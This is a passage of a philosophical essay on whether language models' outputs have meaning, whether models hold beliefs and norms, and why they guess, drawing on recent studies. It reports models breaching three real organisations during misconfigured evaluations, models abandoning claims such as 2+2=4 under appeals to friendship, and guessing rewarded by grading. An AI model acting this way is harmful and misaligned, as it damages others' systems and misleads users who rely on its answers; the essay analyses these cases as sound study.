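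Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. They cite Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the animal "Napoleon".

The aardvark example shows that a new intention can cut a name off from its history, but not that a name loses its history when its user has no intention either way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, although the photocopier intends nothing, because copying preserves what Carson meant. They can fairly object that a chatbot composes new sentences instead of copying old ones. But by accepting the photocopy example, they concede that the intentions behind a meaningful text may belong to somebody other than its producer.

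Grindrod had already argued that outputs can be meaningful even if a model has no thoughts about the world. He doubts that models have such thoughts. A model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words referred to nothing, so in his view learning to predict text doesn't make a model's states about the world. He also thinks the later training on people's ratings is too marginal to change this. But he holds that theories of thought are the wrong guide to whether outputs are meaningful, because words depend on an existing public language in a way that thoughts don't. On Gareth Evans's account of names, some people use a name because they know its bearer, and others pick it up from them. Grindrod thinks a language model can belong to the second group but not the first. "Adam Kalai" in a chatbot's answer would then refer to Kalai because his friends and colleagues use the name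 for him.

Shared names are a problem for any view of this sort. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the proposal that a name in a model's output refers to whoever was the main source of the information connected with it. On that proposal, a chatbot that told a man named Muhammad his credit score might be referring to Muhammad Ali. But in conversation, the question usually settles who is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar allowance when they discuss "tall", a word whose meaning depends on context. They set aside outputs that rely on what a user has written. The question about Kalai's birthday supplied the name, so even by their standards this output is among those more likely to refer to Kalai.

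Grindrod's position seems more plausible for ordinary factual answers, but the choice matters less than one might expect. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that readers give a chatbot's words an *ersatz meaning* by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them. They also describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. That is enough for an output to be false in the sense of being untrue as its readers understand it. On either view, someone who sends Kalai a card in July because of the chatbot's answer has been misled.

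### What believing a birthday would involve

Whether a model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) with a person who sounds out French sentences without understanding them. Whether her words mean anything is debatable, but she certainly has beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question about belief in two, and first ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world. They conclude that the evidence for such states is strong. Besides Othello-GPT, the network that tracks a game board, they cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal states of Llama 2 models trained only on text. In another experiment, a small network learning a kind of clock arithmetic first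 memorised its examples, then switched to a general method that also worked for new sums. The doubts about whether such states represent the world or only what people write about it still apply.

Their second question is whether models have stable dispositions to act on what they represent. Nearly every theory of belief requires this. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour. *Representationalists* require an internal state that has the right content and plays the right part in reasoning and action. A model might contain a representation of 3 July and still not believe that it is Kalai's birthday, because the model has no settled tendency to rely on that representation.

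Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs, because a slight change in a question can produce very different behaviour. One reply they suggest is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes doesn't say what it believes.

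Neither reply is convincing in the birthday case. The first would give us three short-lived agents, each believing a different date, and each belief would explain only the one answer that led us to posit it. We rejected such hidden beliefs in the case of the woman who pressed Button B by mistake. As for the second, a model that wanted to please Kalai would have done better to admit that it didn't know, since he had asked for a date only if it did. The replies are stronger for longer tasks, such as a game of chess, where forty good moves are easier to explain if something is trying to win.

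Agents that write software are even more promising. They make a plan, write the code, test it, and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that they act on beliefs about the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the goal comes from the user, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that training and instructions may produce only a patchwork of competing tendencies. They leave the question of stable dispositions open.

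### Sixteen answers and one number

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested directly whether attributing beliefs to models helps to predict what they do. Their experiment gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

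Smolin and Wilder asked sixteen separate questions about every case. Three of them asked in different ways how probable something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model might have to:

- act if the probability is above 20%;
- accept or refuse a bet that wins four points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't;
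- decide on the basis that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Anyone who simply maximises the expected score should switch from no to yes at the same probability, 1/(4 + 1), in all three.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind a model's answers to each case. They interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed:

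- logit(probability of yes) = α + β × logit(*z*), with β above zero

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). α and β could differ between questions but not between cases, so a higher *z* had to make a yes more likely on every decision. If a model's answers were unrelated to one another, no single number could fit them.

For each new case, they estimated *z* from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, and often answered yes only at a higher probability if the choice was worded as a bet. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of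 *z* estimated from all the other answers.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they show belief. They measured whether a model's answers fit together, and answers can fit together even if all of them are wrong. Their cases also differ from the birthday example because the prompt contained a patient's details or the record of a game, whereas a model has to recall a birthday from training.

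Still, their method suggests the best way to choose between the second and third descriptions. We could ask the model how probable it is that Kalai was born in July, offer it bets at various odds, and ask in which month a friend should buy him a present. An answer of 90%, with bets and advice to match, would be good evidence of a false belief. The date is a guess if the model puts the probability at 8% but still answers 3 July when asked for his birthday.

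The results also bear on whether a belief would belong to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write several different passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for probabilities several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage came before. This gives some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation has its own beliefs when the model reasons first, although that suggestion did little to explain a one-line answer about a birthday.

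### Giving up the round Earth

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others. They would give up a belief about a colleague's birthday as soon as he corrected them, but most would keep believing that the Earth is round even if they couldn't answer a clever argument against it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for this resistance in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They chose five claims: that two and two make four, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

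They appealed to friendship, argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, and exploited the model's earlier concessions, but offered no evidence against the claims themselves. Every model eventually abandoned each claim in at least one conversation, either by endorsing the falsehood or by suspending judgement. The older models often did so for the sake of a supposed friendship or partnership with the user. Some newer ones resisted that appeal but gave in when challenged on whether they could justify any of their claims.

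This is evidence that the models don't protect these claims as people are supposed to protect their deepest convictions. It is weaker evidence about belief in general. Sokol and colleagues counted a claim as lost if a model gave way in any of five attempts, and they don't report how often that happened. They tested neither people nor less important claims, so we can't tell whether the models would give up a birthday any more easily than the shape of the Earth. They excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical, but they grant that a model may have been playing along without saying so, as a person might to end a conversation.

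### Paris, New York and an entertained thought

Other researchers have looked for beliefs inside the model instead of in its answers. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked two models questions, often adding a misleading claim. For example, they might tell a model that, according to the BBC, New York is the capital of France, and then ask it for the real capital. They defined a belief as a representation that emerges inside the model in response to the question, so Paris and New York could be competing beliefs.

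To measure the competition between the two answers, the researchers took internal states from the model as it reasoned, inserted them into a separate run in which the model had to describe them, and checked whether the description mentioned Paris or New York. A belief's *dominance* is the share of the examined states whose descriptions name it, and an answer's lead is its dominance minus the other's. Without a misleading claim in the prompt, the correct answer had a median lead of 0.45 in Google's Gemma 3 and 0.61 in Meta's Llama 3. When the prompt asserted a wrong answer, the correct answer's lead fell to 0.21 in Llama, while in Gemma the wrong answer led by 0.35. The wrong answer did better still when the prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopedia instead of an anonymous Reddit post.

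When researchers strengthened a model's representation of the answer it hadn't chosen, its final decision moved in the expected direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task. This shows that the representations influence the answer. But the researchers counted any shift in the relative scores of the two answers as a success, even if the model would still have chosen the same answer.

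The main weakness is the definition of belief, which also covers thoughts that are merely entertained, like the student's idle thought that Frege was British. A model that reasons at length about why New York can't be the capital of France may have many states from which we could recover "New York". Averaging over the whole of the reasoning, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues do, reduces the effect of passing mentions, but a thought can be prominent throughout the reasoning without the model accepting it. If we found 3 July in the model's states before it answered the question about Kalai, we would know that the date was influencing the answer, but not whether the model took the date to be true or was only guessing.

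The models could also identify, to some extent, which representations were dominant. After thirty examples, they sorted their own states into low, middle and high dominance with 34% to 54% accuracy, where chance is 33%. This ability is modest, but a model would need something like it to detect that it was about to guess.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain in two steps why models guess. The first concerns learning to predict text. They compare giving an answer with what looks like an easier task, sorting answers into valid and invalid ones. Suppose the question about the birthday has 365 possible answers, one true and 364 false. In the sorting task, half of the examples are true dates and half are false ones picked at random. Any model that gives answers can also sort them, if we accept each date to which it assigns a probability above 1/364 and reject the rest. For this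 case, the result that Kalai and colleagues prove is:

- rate of false answers ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − 1/364 − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to the dates we accept and how often those dates are the true ones in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that learning to predict text tends to keep δ small.

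The sorter can make two kinds of error. It may accept false dates, but the model gave each of those a probability above 1/364, so the share of false dates accepted is at most the total probability the model gives them. It may also reject true dates, and the share it rejects is at most the total probability the model gives to rejected dates, plus δ. All rejected dates are false except possibly the true date, which has a probability of at most 1/364 if rejected. The two error rates therefore add up to at most the model's total probability of a false answer, plus 1/364 and δ. Because true and false dates each make up half of the examples, this sum is twice the sorter's overall error rate, which explains the 2 in the result.

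A model that has no information about Kalai might give every date a probability of 1/365. The sorter then rejects everything and is wrong half the time, so the formula implies that at least 99.7% of the model's answers will be false. That is correct, since a blind guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model identify the next. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least about a fifth of them wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", which raises the question of why later training doesn't teach it to.

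In their second step, they answer this by pointing to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. One, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. The usual grading puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

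Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and penalising errors to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. On average, answering then scores higher than "I don't know" only if the probability of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a blind guess at a birthday loses almost three points on average.

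The guess about Kalai's birthday was therefore the right move by the usual grading but wrong by the norm of honest assertion. Someone who states a date outright is expected to believe it and to have some grounds for it. The stallholder at the village fête had asked for guesses about the jar of sweets, but Kalai had asked for an answer only if the chatbot knew it. If the chatbot had guessed his real birthday, the sentence would have been true and a grader would have awarded the point, but the chatbot would still have answered a question it should have declined.

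### Is it bullshit?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "hallucination" is the wrong word for such errors, because it suggests that the model has misperceived something. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it. They call bullshit *soft* if the speaker or system is merely indifferent to truth, and *hard* if there is also an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. On their view, its true statements are bullshit too, because it produces them in the same way as the false ones.

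The description fits a model that has learned only to imitate text, but it fits less well once developers reward correct answers. Under the usual grading, "I don't know" scores no better than a false answer, but a true answer scores higher. A quiz contestant who guesses because there is no penalty isn't indifferent to the truth, since he would much rather be right. He is at fault for presenting a guess in the same tone as an answer he knows.

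The later experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models bullshit. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities stated by capable models fit the decisions they make, which would be surprising if the numbers were just convincing talk. But a consistent fantasist's stated probabilities would also fit their decisions. The models that stopped saying the Earth is round for the sake of a friendship behaved much more like Frankfurt's bullshitter, because nothing they heard was evidence about the Earth's shape. It seems better to call particular answers bullshit than to apply the word to everything a model produces. For the birthday answer, "guess" is more exact and makes it clearer to developers what to change.

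### Wrong target or wrong aim

An *agent*, a model that acts by using software tools, can do harm even if nobody believes what it writes. Its errors may be of two kinds that we already distinguish in people. In an *instrumental mistake*, someone has an acceptable aim but chooses a means that doesn't serve it. For example, a man who has promised to water his neighbour's roses might pick up a can with weedkiller in it. In a *mistake of intention*, the aim itself is wrong, as it would be if the man deliberately dug up the roses because he would rather look at a lawn.

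In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models may have taken the real systems for part of the test. If so, their mistake was instrumental, like that of the man in Austin's story who shot his neighbour's donkey thinking it was his own. Or they may have had the wrong disposition, and would have carried on whether or not the systems were real.

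The breaches alone are consistent with both diagnoses. To choose between them, we need to know what the same models would have done if they had believed the systems were real. Researchers could ask a model how probable it is that a system belongs to somebody outside the test, and see whether its decisions change as its estimate rises. Telling a model that a practice system is real may not be enough, because if the model doesn't believe this, its behaviour shows only how it treats practice systems.

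An agent can also be at fault without a false belief or a harmful aim. Suppose it is 95% confident that a system is part of the test, and that breaching a real system would be 99 times as bad as completing the test would be good. By the same arithmetic as the penalty for wrong answers, it should go ahead only if it is more than 99% confident. If it goes ahead at 95%, its confidence may be reasonable, and the system will be part of the test 19 times out of 20, but the agent is taking too much risk with other people's property. Like the chatbot that guessed the birthday, it acted when it should have stopped or asked.

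These diagnoses require different repairs. If the models mistook real systems for test ones, the evaluators should separate the two properly and tell the models accurately which systems they may touch. If the models would have gone ahead anyway, better information won't help, and the developers have to train them to stop when they lack permission or aren't sure they have it. Training a model to be more cautious wouldn't correct a false belief about where it was, and might make it refuse legitimate tests. Similarly, giving the chatbot Kalai's real birthday would correct that answer, but the chatbot would still guess at other people's birthdays.

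Correcting the evaluations would prevent the same breaches under either diagnosis, but a model with the wrong disposition would still have it in ordinary work, where all the systems are real.

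## Whether a norm constrains only a system that holds it

Developers can train a model to stop whenever it lacks permission to enter a computer system. The model then behaves as a norm requires, but it may not treat the norm as its own standard. One could hold that a norm constrains only a system that treats it that way. If so, a thermometer or a keyboard could never really get anything wrong, and neither could a language model that merely had the habits its developers wanted.

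### Four relations to a norm

A system can stand in several relations to a norm:

- *Measurement*: somebody can compare what the system does with the norm.
- *Purpose*: people or natural selection made the system to meet the norm, or people use it for that.
- *Self-correction*: the system detects its own departures from the norm and corrects them.
- *Acceptance*: the system treats the norm as a reason to act one way rather than another.

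*Holding* a norm means treating it as one's own standard. That requires at least self-correction, and in the full sense it requires acceptance too.

| System and norm | Measurement | Purpose | Self-correction | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer: show the temperature | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat: keep the room at 20°C | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Autocorrect that learns from undone changes: produce the word the writer meant | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
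| Driver who doesn't know the limit: stay under 30 mph | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess player: move bishops diagonally | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat turns on the boiler when the room falls to 18°C. But if its sensor reads three degrees too high, it will keep the room at 17°C and detect nothing wrong. The autocorrect program becomes less likely to change "Nyah" to "nah" after a writer has changed it back, but it learns nothing from a wrong change that the writer overlooks. The driver may accept that people should obey speed limits in general, and he would slow down if he saw the sign. When the chess player notices that her bishop has strayed onto a square of the wrong colour, she puts it back because the rules require it. Nobody made her to follow those rules, so a system can accept a norm without having been built to meet it.

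### What a norm could guide

The argument for restricting norms to the systems that hold them is short:

1. A norm constrains a system only if the norm could guide it.
2. A norm could guide a system only if the system holds the norm.
3. So a norm constrains only the systems that hold it.

It has some appeal, because it would be absurd to urge a thermometer to be more careful. The conclusion also follows from the premises.

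The claim that a norm could guide only those who hold it depends on what "could guide" covers. Roth's daughter Emma didn't hold the rule that one counts each object once, but her father could teach it to her. If "could guide" covers norms a system could learn, the rule could guide Emma even though she didn't yet hold it, and the claim is false. If it covers only norms that can guide a system at that moment, the claim is more plausible. But then it is hard to believe that a norm constrains only the systems it could guide, since Emma was already counting wrongly.

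"Constrains" is also ambiguous. A norm may constrain a system by making some of its behaviour correct and some incorrect, or by influencing what it does, for example by giving it a reason. The claim that a norm constrains only what it could guide is nearly trivial if "constrains" means "influences". It is false if "constrains" means "sets a standard of correctness", because a thermometer that shows 22°C in a room at 20°C is wrong, even though no norm could guide a thermometer. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about guidance, which is compatible with the thermometer's reading being wrong.

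### Toasters, pebbles and table manners

A defender of the restriction could reply that the reading is inconvenient for us, and that only the people who make and use thermometers are subject to a norm. Peter Geach's 1956 work on the word "good" gives a reason to doubt this. He pointed out that we can learn that a distant object is a red car by combining a report from someone who sees that it is red with one from a colour-blind friend who sees that it is a car. We couldn't learn that it is a good car this way, because we have to know what kind of thing something is before we can judge whether it is good.

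In *Normativity* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that some kinds, such as toasters, set a standard for their members, while others, such as pebbles, do not. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does. Thomson also explains some uses of "ought" in terms of defects. A toaster ought to toast bread because a toaster that doesn't is defective. This "ought" applies whether or not the toaster could follow an instruction.

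Thomson's account fits ordinary speech, but it works best when people agree on what kind of thing they are judging. It doesn't determine, for instance, whether we should judge a language model as a predictor of what people write or as a source of information.

Even a clear standard may not matter much. Tristram McPherson distinguishes norms that are merely *formal*, which things can meet or fail to meet, from norms that have real *authority* over what one should do. Suppose a kidnapper will release a child only if a chess player moves her rook diagonally. The move would be incorrect by the rules of chess, but she should still make it.

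Jack Woods, in *The Authority of Formality* (2018), thinks formal norms deserve more respect than this contrast suggests. On his account, people have a distinctive kind of reason to be polite because etiquette matters to them, and it matters to them because of its role in how they judge and treat one another. If he is right, the authority of table manners depends on people holding them. But a visitor who has never heard of the local manners can still be rude by them, so a person can break a formal norm without holding it.

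### A man who sees no reason to be kind

In the best-known defence of a restriction on authority, Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could conclude that he should do it by deliberating soundly from motives he already has. Those motives may need correcting for false beliefs. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin when it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink them, but he has none.

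Williams accepted that if a man treats his wife cruelly, and nothing he cares about would lead him to stop however well he deliberated, then he has no reason to stop. But Williams thought other people could still call the man selfish or brutal. So even on Williams's view, a person can fall short of a standard that gives him no reason to change.

Christine Korsgaard objected that Williams's condition excludes less than it seems to. If reason alone could move any rational person to be kind, then sound deliberation would lead the cruel husband to kindness, and he would have a reason to be kind. This dispute is about what deliberation can achieve, so it arises only for systems that deliberate. A thermometer has no reasons on either view, though it can still give a wrong reading.

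### Error that a frog could notice

In *Interaction and Representation*, Mark Bickhard argues that a state can represent something for a system only if the system itself could detect that the state was in error, a criterion he calls *system-detectable error*. On theories such as Millikan's, whether a frog misrepresents a pebble depends on what helped its ancestors, and the frog knows nothing about that. Bickhard concludes that such theories, which rely on an outside standard, describe error only for an observer who already knows about the frog, the pebble and the history.

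His alternative starts with choosing between actions. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk it will probably jump into the water. To choose, it needs something inside it that indicates which actions are available and which internal state each would lead to. If the frog flicks its tongue and enters a different state than the one indicated, the indication has failed. That failure is an event inside the frog and can affect what it does next, even if the frog doesn't know what a pebble is.

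Bickhard is right that only errors a system can detect can guide it. An autocorrect program can't learn from a wrong change that leaves no trace in it. But an error nobody can detect can still be an error. Suppose a woman believes that her great-grandmother was born in Cork. Her great-grandmother was actually born in Kerry, but a fire has destroyed the only record. Nobody can find out, but the woman's belief is still false. Bickhard could reply that she can detect many of her other errors, and that this is what makes her beliefs representations at all. That requirement is more reasonable, but it allows for errors the system can't detect.

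A system may also detect an error by finding that two of its states conflict, without comparing either with the world. The Polish article *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego* (2020) defends such a coherence-based account of detectable error. For example, a car's satnav might place the car in the middle of a lake while the wheel sensors show it travelling at forty miles an hour. The conflict shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the position, the map or the sensors.

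### A cell that needs food

Even if a system can detect departures from a norm, something has to set that norm. For the thermostat, the person who turned the dial sets it. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, argues that living things don't need anyone to set their norms. An atom can last for billions of years in isolation, whereas a candle flame or a living cell persists only as long as energy and materials flow through it. The flame helps keep itself going by melting wax and drawing in fresh oxygen. On Bickhard's account, whatever helps such a process persist serves a function for it.

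A bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar is rising and tumbles in a random direction when the concentration falls. Bickhard treats this ability to switch between activities as a more advanced kind of self-maintenance than that of a flame, which can only burn.

He also objects to the selected-effects theory. The first organ to do something useful had no history of selection, yet selection could favour it only because it was already useful. He infers that the theory presupposes the kind of norm it is meant to explain. A defender could answer that selection needs only a difference in how many offspring survive, which isn't a norm.

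Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, built a mathematical model of an organism that sets its own norms. They contrast it with a coffee machine, which counts as broken only because of what its designers or users want. Their model cell contains a chemical, A, that turns food, F, into more A and also decays. If the letters stand for concentrations, then with the numbers they chose:

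- rate of change of A = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The positive term is the production of new A, and the others are the reverse reaction and decay. The cell is dead when A is zero. To find out whether it can also stay alive at a steady level, we set the rate to zero and divide by A, which gives 0.075A² − 0.5FA + 1 = 0. This equation has a solution only if F is at least about 1.1. With less food than that, the cell dies however much A it starts with. With F at 1.4, A settles at about 7.57 if it starts above 1.76, and the cell dies if A starts below that.

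The boundary between living and dying therefore comes from the cell's own chemistry. Barandiaran and Egbert call a cell beyond the boundary *precarious* if it is still alive and would recover with more food. The smallest increase in food that would save it measures how badly it is doing, so the norm has degrees. The cell *follows* the norm if its movements tend to bring about the increase it needs, as when it swims towards food.

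The model shows precisely where the boundary is, but not why a cell that crosses it has failed. A flame also goes out when the oxygen runs low, and nobody thinks it has done anything wrong. Barandiaran and Egbert answer, drawing on Kant, that a norm for a thing can come from the conditions that make its existence possible. This gives a clear sense in which food is good for the cell, but it is too narrow as a general account of norms because it covers only staying alive. A Pacific salmon that dies soon after spawning, for example, has behaved exactly as a healthy salmon does.

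### Correct, or only seemingly correct?

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, hold that a cell on its own has only dispositions and cannot establish or follow norms. They illustrate the difference with Manolo, a heavy smoker who lights a cigarette whenever he sees one. When his doctor warns him that he is likely to develop a chronic lung disease, he realises that he must stop. He still has the disposition to smoke, but a norm now prevents him from acting on it. Nothing comparable seems to happen in a bacterium.

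People who think norms have to be social argue mainly that anyone who follows a norm must be able to distinguish what is correct from what merely seems correct. They believe nobody could learn this distinction without having been corrected by others.

The distinction is a good test of whether a system holds a norm. If someone put the bacterium in a chemical that affected its sensors as sugar does but didn't feed it, the bacterium would swim towards the chemical until it starved, and so fail the test. The doctor's warning works because Manolo wants to stay healthy, and he might have reached the same conclusion by himself after struggling up a flight of stairs, so his case doesn't show that norms come only from other people. The argument shows that the cell doesn't hold a standard, but it leaves open whether one applies to it.

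Wilfrid Sellars used the term *pattern-governed behaviour* for behaviour that falls between obeying a rule and merely happening to conform to it. When a honeybee returns from a good source of nectar, it performs a dance that directs other bees there. The bee has no rule in mind, but each movement occurs because it belongs to a pattern that helped earlier bees to survive. Sellars thought that children's first use of language was similar, with training by adults in place of natural selection.

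He later distinguished rules about what somebody *ought to do* from rules about how something *ought to be*. His example of the second kind is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The chimes can't follow this rule, but the rule implies that somebody ought to make sure they strike on time. Similarly, a child ought to come to say "red" in the presence of red things. At first only her parents understand this rule and act on it. Once she has learned enough, she can correct herself and eventually teach other children.

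Sellars's account is a strong reason to reject the view that a norm constrains only a system that holds it. Parents can correct a child only because what she says already departs from a standard. If norms applied only to those who held them, her parents would have nothing to correct until she had finished learning.

### Leaves at the door of a hut

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom rejected two simple accounts of norms. One identifies norms with stated rules. But people can apply a stated rule correctly or incorrectly, and if only another rule could settle which, that rule would need a further rule for its own application, and so on without end. The other account identifies norms with regularities in what people do. But, as with addition and quus, an action that breaks one regularity will conform to another, so no action would simply be wrong.

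Brandom concluded that norms exist first in people's practice of treating one another's actions as correct or incorrect. He imagined a community in which a person may enter a certain hut only if he shows a leaf from the right kind of tree. The members enforce this rule by beating anyone who enters without one, though they may never have stated it.

The beatings form a pattern too, and that pattern fits many rules. Brandom therefore didn't try to reduce the norm to facts about who gets beaten. Members can punish someone by mistake, so their punishing is itself subject to norms. This avoids the objection but leaves norms partly unexplained, because the account never reaches a description of the community that doesn't mention norms.

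A stranger who walks into the hut without a leaf has broken the rule, even though he has never heard of it, because the community holds the norm and applies it to him. Brandom's view therefore supports a weaker restriction, that a social norm exists only if *somebody* holds it. This restriction also fits the claim that an artefact's behaviour counts as a mistake only in relation to the living things that make or use it.

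### Can an optimiser hold a norm?

A further question is whether a language model could hold a norm itself. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that no system can if maximising a score determines everything it does. Sarma distinguishes being governed by a norm from merely being evaluated against one. The words "The defendant was at the scene" may come from a recording or a witness. We can check whether the recording is accurate, but only the witness can keep or break an obligation to tell the truth.

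Sarma thinks that a system governed by norms needs two abilities. It must treat some boundaries as fixed, which no gain elsewhere could justify crossing, and it must stop when it is about to cross one. The alarm that stops it can't be another calculation, because the calculations may be what has gone wrong, and checking them with more calculations would lead to a regress. Sarma compares the alarm to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove. A pilot whose instruments contradict each other should likewise stop what they are doing, whereas an autopilot may go on calculating from readings that no longer make sense.

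According to Sarma, a system trained on people's ratings can neither treat a norm as non-negotiable nor really stop. The training combines accuracy, politeness and everything else into one score, so if accuracy adds 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A refusal doesn't count as stopping, because it is just another output that the system produces when it scores highest.

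The argument moves too quickly from how developers train a model to what the trained model does. Sarma considers the objection that evolution also optimised human beings, and replies that the mechanisms it produced now work by their own logic and don't calculate fitness. The same reply can be made about language models. Training adjusted a model's parameters to raise a score, but when the model answers a question, it normally calculates which token to write next, not that score. It might have learned to treat some things as out of the question.

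Maximising a score is also compatible with fixed boundaries. A typical chess program chooses the move with the highest score, but it scores only legal moves, so no score could make it move a rook diagonally. Sarma would call this a constraint that engineers imposed from outside, and adds that no finite list of rules could capture a norm such as honesty. Both points are reasonable, but they concern whose boundary it is and how widely it applies. Neither shows that maximising a score conflicts mathematically with having fixed boundaries.

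Sarma's conditions may be too strict. A woman who misses lunch with a friend because she is taking an injured child to hospital still holds the norm that one should keep promises, but she has weighed it against something more important.

Sarma also claims that outside observers can show that a system lacks the capacity to be governed by norms, but never that a system has this capacity. Sarma's evidence that a system lacks it includes flattery and invented facts. Yet Sarma accepts that people with the capacity sometimes fail to use it, so such failures alone can't show that a model lacks it.

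### Making a norm harder to keep

A more practical proposal is to see what happens when keeping a norm becomes harder. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, distinguishes commitment to a norm from conformity to it. People can be committed to a norm they sometimes break, as long as they accept criticism and try to do better, and they can also conform to a norm without being committed to it.

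Fleig-Goldstein's test uses what he calls a *meta-reflective capacity*, the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. Suppose a chess program can look five moves ahead and uses the best method available to it. If it becomes able to look fifty moves ahead but keeps using the same method when that method is no longer the best, it lacks this capacity for chess. Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity with respect to that goal.

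Commitments come in degrees on this account. One vegan will eat meat if she is very hungry or if refusing would be rude, and another only if she is starving on a desert island. One person is more strongly committed than another if the second would break the commitment under all the conditions in which the first would, and under at least one more. If one person would break it only out of hunger and another only out of politeness, neither has the stronger commitment.

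The test can also distinguish weakness from an exception to the norm. Two people might eat meat on the island, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking the norm doesn't apply to the starving. If they became better at resisting hunger, the first might stop eating meat, but the second would have no reason to.

Fleig-Goldstein applies the test to language models by changing their prompts. When told that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 might apologise and agree, but GPT-4 kept to 6. He takes GPT-4's response as a sign of a real but limited commitment to norms of reasoning. By contrast, some image generators asked for a room with no elephant produced one with an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and then produced another elephant. The limits of such commitments can be hard to find. In the experiments by Sokol and colleagues, the models were much newer, yet each gave up the claim that 2 + 2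 is 4 in at least one conversation.

The proposal implies that a toaster resourceful enough to fetch bread when it had none, and to order more when the bread bin was empty, would be committed to making toast. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this because he thinks commitments differ only in strength and in what they are directed at.

A harder case is a burglar who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop him. He does so even when he is late or other drivers hoot at him, and he slows down as soon as he notices he has gone over it. He passes the test, but he would speed if the police were on strike. Fleig-Goldstein discusses a similar case, a system that recycles only to appear virtuous, and considers it committed to recycling as part of a larger commitment to deceive. The test detects self-correction, and perhaps some sort of commitment, but it doesn't by itself show that a system accepts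 the norm as a reason. To find that out, one also has to change what the system gains by complying.

### A constitution for a model in training

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a long document that describes the character and values it wants them to have and that it uses in training them. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone create biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. On most other matters, Anthropic explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. It also says it hopes Claude will come to endorse these values as its own.

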